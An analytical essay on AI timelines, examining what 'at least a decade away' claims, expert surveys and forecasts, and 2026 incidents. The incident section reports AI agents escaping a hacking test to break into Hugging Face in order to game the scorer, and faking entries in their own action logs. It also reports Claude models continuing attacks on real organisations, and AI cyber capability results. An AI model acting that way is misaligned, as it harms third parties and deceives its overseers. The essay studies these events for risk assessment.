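# How far away is dangerous AI, and what should be done first?

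## What "at least a decade away" claims

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Researchers have made them since the 1950s, when the field began. They matter today largely because people fear dangerous AI, meaning AI that could cause or enable a catastrophe, either through misuse or by acting against its operators' intentions.

Published forecasts vary widely. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, brought forward its forecast for AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The largest single reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside evaluator's study of how much Anthropic's AI speeds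 up the company's own research. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed an expert panel in spring 2026, and the panel's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, was 2050. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of AI forecasts, lists that date alongside several earlier ones.

A common, modest-sounding reply to the early dates is that dangerous AI is at least a decade away. Someone who says this has a certain kind of machine in mind, thinks it very unlikely before about 2036, and usually draws a conclusion about what deserves attention in the meantime. Two people can agree about the machine but disagree about the odds, or agree about both and still draw opposite conclusions about what to do.

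### Which event

Seriously harmful misuse is the milestone that requires the least from AI. A person supplies the goal and the persistence, so the AI has to be good at only one dangerous task, such as breaking into computers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) refers to several high-profile hacking incidents that year driven by AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. None of these incidents amounts to a catastrophe, but they make it hard to defend the claim that harmful capability is at least a decade away.

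The next two milestones concern AI development itself. Forecasters watch them because AI that does AI research could make later milestones arrive sooner. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as AI that a company building AGI would keep using for software engineering even if the alternative to giving it up were laying off all its human software engineers. Lifland and colleagues use a similar test with a higher bar for a superhuman AI researcher, which exists roughly when a company would rather fire its human researchers and rely only on automated ones than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Both tests depend on what a company would prefer, so neither requires the AI to do every part of the job better than a person.

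AGI comes next in the usual ordering, and superintelligence last. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (elifland, bhalstead and colleagues, 2025) describes superintelligence as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Only part of this order is logically necessary. Any superintelligence is also an AGI, but a machine could in principle match ordinary professionals in all fields before or after it outdid the best AI researchers. Misuse can do serious harm at any stage, so a person who is sure that superintelligence is at least a decade away can consistently believe that someone might use AI for a devastating attack next year.

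AGI is the milestone people name most often and define least consistently. In 2016 Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the evidence on timelines for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was deciding how seriously to take risks from AI. He used the older term "high-level machine intelligence" and tried to define it precisely, as a machine that performs at least as well as the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations on the US government's list, after no more than six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. He added that someone worried about losing control of AI might instead ask when a machine could, at any cost, match the 90th-percentile worker in each of a few occupations, such as AI research, computer security, negotiation and intelligence analysis.

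The choice between those tests could shift the date by many years. Muehlhauser expected that a machine would probably be vastly superhuman in many occupations on the long list by the time it reached human level in the last one. If so, the abilities that make AI dangerous might arrive well before AGI does on the broad definition, so even a correct forecast that AGI is far off might not be reassuring.

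Forecasts for different milestones therefore do not belong on one scale. Lee lines up three from 2026. The investor Nathan Benaich closed the predictions in his annual *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027" and gave no definition. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had, in April, put the automated coder at 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, with its median of 2050, was answering a question about AI that outperforms professionals in the top tenth across non-physical work and costs no more than five times as much as a person. Someone who reads off only the years sees a quarrel spanning more than two decades. But a single forecaster could hold both of the defined views, expecting AI to take over coding in 2028 and the remaining professions to need another twenty years. (The cost limits alone differ greatly: Muehlhauser's machine could cost 2,000 times as much as the panel's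 and still count.)

It is reasonable to compare different people's dates for the same milestone if they assume the same conditions, or one person's dates for different milestones. A forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown, for example, does not apply if governments impose one. When both the person and the milestone differ, little can be inferred. A system that reaches a demanding milestone also reaches any easier one contained in it, so the harder milestone cannot be more probable by a given year. But the easier milestone may come much earlier, so a late date for AGI does not show that the automated coder is also far off, let alone harmful misuse.

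### How probable within ten years

Once the milestone is defined, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date it arrives. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not, and the early tail is the probability that lies well before the median. "At least a decade away" is a lower-bound claim, meaning that the milestone will almost certainly not arrive before a given date. This requires the early tail to be very small, so a forecaster's median alone isn't enough to tell whether they accept the claim.

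Two forecasters might both put the median 20 years away. One sees no reason why the decisive advance should come in any particular year, so he assumes a constant annual hazard, meaning the same probability of arrival each year if the milestone has not yet arrived. A median of 20 years then implies a hazard of about 3.4% a year. The chance of no arrival within *t* years is 0.5^(*t*/20), so the chance of arrival within ten years is 1 − 0.5^(10/20), or about 29%.

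The other forecaster believes the remaining work will take a fairly predictable time. Her probability follows a bell curve centered on year 20, with a standard deviation of 7 years. Year 10 is about 1.43 standard deviations before the center, so about 8% of her probability falls before then.

| Chance of arrival within | Constant annual hazard | Bell curve, standard deviation 7 years |
|---|---|---|
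| 5 years | 16% | 2% |
| 10 years | 29% | 8% |
| 20 years | 50% | 50% |
| 40 years | 75% | over 99% |

Only the second forecaster comes near a lower-bound claim, and even she allows about one chance in thirteen that dangerous AI arrives within ten years. She would have to reduce her standard deviation to about 6 years to get that figure under 5%, and to about 4 years to get it under 1%. The first forecaster, if he kept his constant hazard, would need a median of roughly 135 years to get his ten-year figure under 5%. So a lower-bound claim needs either a very distant median or fairly precise knowledge of how long the remaining work will take. Uncertainty about the date does not support such a claim, because it means putting some probability on the early years as well as the late ones.

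If ten years passed without the milestone, the first forecaster would still put his median 20 years ahead, while the second would now put hers a little under 11 years ahead. This bears on an old complaint that AI is always a few decades off. Muehlhauser judged by eye that the median published forecast had slipped by about one year per calendar year, and he suspected that people with no idea of the date name something between 10 and 50 years away. That may well be the explanation, but a forecaster who believed in a constant hazard would produce the same drift without making a mistake.

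Real forecasts seldom follow either of these curves. The philosopher Toby Ord collected a number of them in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) and found that they often peak in the near future, with a long tail of later dates. His main example was Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and he left a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. (His group's November update has since replaced these figures.) Part of the reason for the long tail, as one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters explained to a reader, is that growth in computing power and human labour slows the further one projects. A milestone that isn't reached in the near term could therefore fall anywhere in a wide span of years.

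Ord's own forecast shows how far apart a median and a lower bound can be. It concerns "transformative AI", which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, about twelve years off, but his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100, and he puts the chance that it arrives in the next five years at about one in five. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Ord cannot rule out arrival within nine months, though he thinks it less likely. He could therefore agree that transformative AI is probably more than a decade away, but not that it is *at least* a decade away.

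### What "short" and "long" timelines have meant

People in this debate usually describe themselves as having "short" or "long" timelines, and both words have changed their meaning. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, traced the change in her newsletter, *Rising Tide* (Toner, 2025). She recalled that before ChatGPT's release in 2022, people with short timelines thought there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within a lifetime, perhaps in as little as 10 or 20 years. People with long timelines answered that nothing pointed to such systems in, say, the next 30 years. Even the short-timelines view took some courage to hold in public. Toner mentions an 8,500-word post from 2016 defending a probability of just over 10% for such AI by 2036.

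Muehlhauser's review, from the same year, gives a fair picture of the evidence then available. He cited a 2014 survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, whose median answers were a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2024, a decade after publication, and a 50% chance by 2050. Muehlhauser himself confidently predicted that no such machine would exist within ten years.

He acknowledged that people usually set such a lower bound by listing what current systems could not do, such as hierarchical planning or long-term memory, and then guessing the shortest route to supplying it all. He had not seen anyone, himself included, base one on much more than gut feeling. He concluded that people knew "very little" about timelines, and his 70% interval ran from about 10 to 120 years. If the remaining 30% divides evenly between the two ends, the first decade gets about 15%, which is hard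 to reconcile with a confident prediction that nothing would happen in it. He did call the interval unstable. Still, if a careful reviewer's lower bound and stated range could conflict like this, less careful claims of the same kind deserve some suspicion.

By 2025, a "long" timeline meant a shorter wait than it once had. Toner wrote in a title that "long" timelines had "gotten crazy short", and according to Ord, many firm proponents of long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, as proponents of short timelines once did. Ord's example of a long timeline comes from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median estimate for the full automation of remote work is 2045. At the short end, Ord quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in 2025 that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030. Amodei's claim is an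 upper bound, and it needs evidence as strong as a lower bound does, in his case that a later arrival is very unlikely.

One reader who replied to Toner's post on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Toner had described a shift among people she knew in technology circles. The reader wrote that two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI might soon replace them, and they had laughed. The reader allowed that the physicists might not know the latest AI, but added that technologists might not know how hard physics is. The anecdote is weak evidence about expert opinion, but it suggests that "long" still means roughly "never in my career" to many people outside the field, so the word is not very informative without a number and a milestone.

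The two camps' forecasts have changed more than their recommendations. In Toner's account, the short camp wanted to start immediately on safety research, international agreement about which systems are too dangerous to build, and protecting AI companies against theft, because this work might take years or decades. The long camp thought it was a waste of time and wanted to focus on bias, surveillance and poor labour conditions. Toner considers this a perfectly sensible disagreement when "long" meant thirty years or more. It makes much less sense at ten to twenty years, because the long camp's own dates now fall within the period that the short camp thought it needed to prepare. For example, if an international agreement takes fifteen years to build and dangerous AI could arrive in as little as ten, an effort that starts now could finish five years too late.

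Therefore, "at least a decade away" justifies leaving preparation for later only if we add another premise. That premise could be that useful preparation is quick. Another possibility, which seems more serious to us, is that work done now will be out of date when it is needed.

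## Dangers already seen in today's systems

During tests in 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of several real organisations, and the newest models did better at simulated attacks than their testers expected. Whether these events point towards a catastrophe depends on which part of the danger they reveal.

To do serious harm, an AI system needs the capability, a tendency (its own or its user's) to use that capability harmfully, and the opportunity, meaning access to a target and no safeguard that stops it in time. In misuse the tendency comes from a person, but when an AI acts against its operators' intentions, it has to come from the model. Most tests measure one of these three conditions and artificially supply the others. For example, testers who want to know whether a model can break into a network usually remove its safeguards and tell it to try.

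### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's platform, where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent has to exploit a specified software flaw and bring back a hidden string as proof. The agents had no authorised internet access, and OpenAI meant each to work alone.

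*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had begun communicating through an internal OpenAI system. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offered to the public. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran their own commands on dozens of the company's servers and took credentials and some private data.

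The agents were trying to pass a test that many of them could not pass honestly. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the specified way. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 included 93% of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool the test's automated scorer, whereas Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had gone there to look for answers. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct string for any task. But they had read the test's published description and expected the scorer to reject a string obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check, so the attack did not raise the agents' scores.

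The incident is evidence of what agents tend to do, as well as what they can do. Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly joined in, even though they wrote in their reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task. Some gave up their own chance of success to run experiments that might help the others. A few agents refused to take part. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained small faked entries. Whenever the agents gave a reason for this, it was to fool the scorer. But human investigators rely on the same records, and those studying this incident had to work with the faked entries.

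Two of the three investigators work for METR and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but the investigators say it made no important cuts beyond those the report mentions. They could not run the main model themselves. They had so much material that they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain. Their account of the main events seems reliable, since it matches OpenAI's own.

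The damage fell far short of a catastrophe. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products, and describes the private data taken from Hugging Face as limited. The length of time the activity went on is more worrying. One OpenAI team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp its significance. OpenAI's security monitoring did not lead it to the agents until 19 July. That day the agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters.

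OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitors after the breach, and an attack it has already studied is easier to recognise than a new one.

### Breaches through an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the systems of a total of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The models used basic methods and did not need to break out of the test environment.

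The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real system, and it carried on. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then talked itself back into believing that it was in a simulation. It published malicious code that ran on 15 real systems.
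- An unreleased research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it had worked out that its target was real, though by then it had already broken in.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend). That seems mostly right. Anthropic had instructed the models to attack, misinformed them about where they were and left the connection open, so it was responsible for most of their tendency to attack and all of their opportunity to do so. This description fits the behaviour of Opus 4.7 least well. Anthropic was also judging its own models, and was still discussing an outside review with METR when it published its account. Neither of the two victims it had managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

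The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an accident during testing. In August it reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. AISI paused its riskiest tests, and by the start of October it had tightened its controls enough to resume most of them, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Three organisations with unusual expertise in these risks therefore failed to contain their own tests in the same year.

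### Breaking into defended networks

OpenAI publishes thresholds for dangerous capability and has to strengthen its safeguards when a model crosses one. A model reaches the highest level for hacking, called Critical, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named GPT-6 Astra as the first model at this level.

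Astra got a perfect score on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the test material in training, so it assembled 20 more recent flaws, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra built complete attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. However, two targets are fewer than the "many" in OpenAI's definition, and OpenAI was judging its own model.

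Astra also showed less tendency to misbehave than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI set traps modelled on the Hugging Face incident, using ExploitGym's hardest tasks. Sol, running without production safeguards, went for the traps in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI had just spent weeks working on this kind of misbehaviour, so Astra's result may not carry over to situations that look different from these tests.

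AISI's simulated networks provide an outside check on capability.

| Simulated network | Model | Runs in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Later version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Later version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
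| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, and the next best model averaged 16. The network was small, weakly protected and undefended, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives later results for the same network and for a second one, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had failed to finish. The improvement came from a newer version of the same model, so checking for progress only when a new model is released is not always safe.

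AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much better protected network with no planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

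Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports those costs, along with several caveats. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI was responding to intrusions, and one standard Windows defence was off for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also let the models skip an intended stage of the attack.

AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is a fair description of the models' abilities, since they might have done better with more money or a human guide. It is less convincing for attacks on real companies, where a good security team might well notice an intruder at some point in 15 hours.

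Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre likewise said the result does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Real attackers can also choose weaker targets. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack took down some of the UK Department for Work and Pensions' online services for days. Neither report explains how much the AI contributed, so they are weak evidence of what it made possible.

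### Discoveries about encryption

In early December, three US agencies responsible for cybersecurity said in a joint statement that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The statement does not name the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. After consulting the companies, the agencies concluded that there was no immediate and widespread threat. But they expect criminals and hostile states to get hold of such AI, and want industry and government to upgrade their systems faster.

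Other statements that week differed in tone. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the National Security Agency, one of the three agencies, separately called the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". Anthropic said its own results on encryption had no practical consequences for today's security systems, according to Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat*. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed on "a big deal" but could not give all the details, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. These statements can all be true, since a method may be alarming in principle and still useless in practice for years, but outsiders cannot check them while the details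 are secret.

A discovery of this kind is harder to contain than a model. OpenAI can restrict access to Astra or switch it off. But once a company has a written method for breaking a cipher, someone could steal the method and use it without any AI. CBS News raises the possibility of such a theft.

### Chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic finds that Claude Opus 5.5 reaches its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons but not its separate threshold for help with novel ones. This finding is about the model's capability and does not show how many people could turn its help into a working weapon.

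*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) examined that step in a controlled trial. Language models were already outscoring experts on written tests of planning and troubleshooting laboratory work, but such tests don't measure manual skill or whether a beginner can get useful answers from a model. In the trial, 153 novices attempted synthetic biology laboratory work of a kind with both legitimate and harmful uses. They were randomly assigned to work with language models or with only the internet. The success rate was 5.2% with language models and 6.6% without.

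The trial was carefully run, with a preregistered plan, independent adjudicators and a statistical analysis fixed before the researchers learned who had been in which group. Its weakness is the small number of successes. The percentages correspond to about 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, so one more success in the first group would have removed most of the difference. A rough 95% interval for the effect of language models runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better. The trial therefore makes it very unlikely that mid-2025 models turned most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it cannot rule out that they nearly doubled a low success rate, which could matter a great deal if many people were trying to make a weapon.

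The participants were also beginners, and a model might be more help to someone with some training who is stuck on a particular step. The models tested are now well over a year old. In hacking, AISI found that no model could complete any expert-level exercises before April 2025, while Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them a year later. Progress in biology may have been slower where manual skill is the obstacle. Still, the trial is much better evidence about the models of 2025 than about today's, and it does not contradict Anthropic's finding about a later model.

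### Has the danger begun?

Deliberate hacking with AI is already a danger. The capability exists and many people would misuse it, so the main obstacle is a lack of opportunity. OpenAI limits Astra's most advanced hacking functions to selected users and has trained it to refuse harmful requests. But when OpenAI tested attempts to get around its safeguards, the model on its own failed to refuse 8.5% of requests. OpenAI also expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities seen at Hugging Face before long, and their developers may impose fewer restrictions. A catastrophe would require greater harm, such as lasting damage to power or water supplies across a country, and none of the tests described here measured whether AI could cause that.

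Loss of control is harder to judge. One view is that the breaches were ordinary security failures in which the intruder was an AI model. The developers had removed safeguards and told the models to attack something, and Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing its own goal. The remedies are also familiar: properly cutting the connection, monitoring the agents, and training them to stop when a task is impossible. OpenAI found that running a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls could reduce its tendency to attack surrounding systems more than a hundredfold.

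This view explains Anthropic's incidents well, but the Hugging Face incident less well. Anthropic had accidentally left its models connected, whereas OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws and used them to get out. A barrier that held a weaker model may therefore fail against a stronger one that can find such flaws, even if the developer makes no new mistake. Containment also depends on someone noticing when it has failed. Anthropic's earliest incident took place in April, and the company didn't find it until late July.

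It would also be an exaggeration to say that loss of control has already begun. A catastrophic loss of control would require AI that keeps pursuing its aim while people are trying to stop it. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to get a better test score, and they directed their deception at a computer program. They did little to disguise their written reasoning, so investigators could reconstruct much of what happened. Agents with the same skills and a reason to hide from people would be far more dangerous, but neither company's investigation found any such agents.

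Anyone confident that dangerous AI is at least another decade away now has to explain why agents would take that long to go from deceiving a scorer to deceiving people. One explanation might be that the agents would have held back if cheating had required seriously harming people. OpenAI and the outside investigators agreed not to investigate whether this was true.

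## What experts and forecasters say, and how past forecasts turned out

Whether that step takes two years or twenty depends on AI that nobody has built yet, so people who want a date usually ask experts. Their answers differ by decades, and in one survey, two versions of what looks like the same question produced dates 56 years apart. But experts and forecasters have also made many shorter-term predictions about AI, and enough of these can now be checked to give some idea of how far to trust the longer-term ones.

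### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has asked published AI researchers nearly the same questions four times since 2016. The main question is about high-level machine intelligence, which the group's *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts asks respondents to ignore tasks where being human is inherently an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to judge what is feasible, whether or not employers would adopt it. This definition sets a much higher bar than Muehlhauser's.

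For the latest round, in December 2024, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of five leading conferences or in a leading journal. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, 2,052 people responded, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042.

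AI Impacts also asks when machines could take over every occupation. Earlier answers to that question appear in a review by the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues' *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). (Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers checked and revised it.)

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
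|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

In 2016, the expected date for AI to be able to do every task was 2061. Over the next eight years, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. The largest drop came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT appeared.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports on a survey of experts conducted in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by some time around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Researchers in 2024 named a date at the early end of that 2040–2050 range, though the comparison is rough because the definitions and the people differ. If experts always thought AI was the same number of years away, their date should have moved to the 2050s or 2060s by now.

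The early end of the forecasts matters more than the median for the claim about a decade. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the respondents' combined forecast gave such AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, four years after they answered. So the group did not collectively believe that such AI was at least a decade away, even though its median forecast was 24 years away.

A combined forecast can differ from a typical researcher's forecast. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and then merge the curves, and both steps require judgement. Suppose one researcher sees a 90% chance of arrival by 2040 and another sees a 10% chance. Averaging their answers gives 50%, though neither thinks the odds are even. A combined 10% chance of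 early arrival could mean that nearly everyone allows a small chance, or that a minority thinks it very likely. AI Impacts points out that individual researchers disagreed a great deal in 2023, so it would be wrong to present 2042 as what AI researchers "believe".

### How the wording changes the answer

The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is hard to defend logically. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in 2024 it was 56 years later. AI Impacts gives most questions to random subsets of its respondents, so a difference between the groups can't explain a gap of that size.

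Sarma and colleagues describe the question about occupations as covering economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain a later date, but the survey asked only when it would be possible to automate every occupation. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of things computers already do fairly well, while "every occupation" makes them think of nurses, plumbers and judges. If so, the respondents have not thought through what "every task" includes, and might give a date later than 2042 on reflection. But someone could equally argue that they confuse automating a job with persuading society to accept it, which would make 2098 too late.

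AI Impacts also varies how it asks for probabilities. It gives some respondents a list of years and asks for the chance that the milestone will have arrived by each, and it gives others a list of probabilities and asks for the year that matches each. Someone with a settled view would give the same forecast either way. Sarma and colleagues find that framing effects like this can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition of the milestone stays the same, which suggests that many respondents form their views on the spot.

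So the individual dates deserve little confidence, but the direction of change deserves more, since AI Impacts has kept its wording almost identical and both dates have come closer in every survey since 2022. AI Impacts' *FAQ* grants that the forecasts are probably not very reliable, but argues that they disprove the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried. The forecasts also show that anyone making the claim about a decade cannot appeal to a consensus of AI researchers, though they may have other good reasons for ruling out early arrival.

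Some surveys cited in this debate contain no dates. In one that Tech Brew (2025) covered, 51% of researchers said that AI research would inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed, but nobody asked them when. The Decoder reported on a survey of 475 people, two-thirds of them academics, for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Most doubted that language models would lead to AGI, but they might still expect a different method to succeed soon.

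### Who replies, and how old the answers are

Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 responded, down from 15% in 2023. This would be a serious problem if researchers who expect powerful AI soon were much more likely to reply. To reduce that risk, AI Impacts described the topic in its 2023 invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and paid respondents. Of those who answered any question, 95% finished the survey. AI Impacts also looked up the backgrounds of many people who had not responded. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were somewhat less likely to take part, and those who did expected high-level machine intelligence earlier, so their underrepresentation makes the survey's dates slightly too late.

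Most of the *FAQ* defends the survey's results on human extinction, though, and checks on those results may not work for timelines. For example, AI Impacts found the same median extinction risk among respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, but it does not report that comparison for timelines.

The more important omission is probably people at the leading AI companies. AI Impacts thinks its survey includes too few of them, because these companies publish less and less at the conferences from which it draws its sample. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found that the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth in AI than those at the frontier companies. A fuller sample would therefore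 probably give earlier dates, but it's less clear that these would be more accurate. Company researchers see new models first, but their careers, and often the value of their shares, depend on AI's success.

The survey is also old. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, 21 months after it asked the questions, so respondents had not seen any model released in 2025 or 2026. Between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, which were 14 months apart, the date by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task moved five years earlier. At that rate, a survey in December 2026 would give a date of about 2033. This is only an illustration, but it shows that a delay of this length can matter as much as the framing of the question.

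More recent evidence is of lower quality. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. This is probably the survey of 103 published researchers that the news site Cybernews ran online from 1 to 9 October. In that survey, 39.2% favoured slowing down and 15.7% a temporary pause, according to Playtech's Romanian report, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

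Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. By this fairly loose standard, 22.3% of respondents thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Sampling error alone could move the 66% total by about 9 percentage points in either direction. Since 52.4% thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, at least 18% must have thought this and also put AGI no more than five years away.

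### Panels and forecasting platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting other subjects, especially geopolitics. The survey that produced the 2050 date ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, much more recently than AI Impacts' latest survey.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the full definition of AGI used for that date. Within the cost limit already mentioned, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each. The median expert gave an 80% chance that such a system would exist before 2100. Assuming it would, the experts' median date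 was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

People often leave out the assumption and quote 2050 as the date by which the panel thinks AGI is as likely as not. Multiplying the probabilities gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050, and the overall chance would reach 50% only in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person.)

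If 20% of the probability falls before the end of 2039, then roughly 12–16% falls before the end of 2036, depending on how evenly it is spread. So even a panel with late dates and a strict definition gives AGI about a one in seven chance of arriving within a decade. Someone who says that AGI is *at least* a decade away is considerably more confident than this panel.

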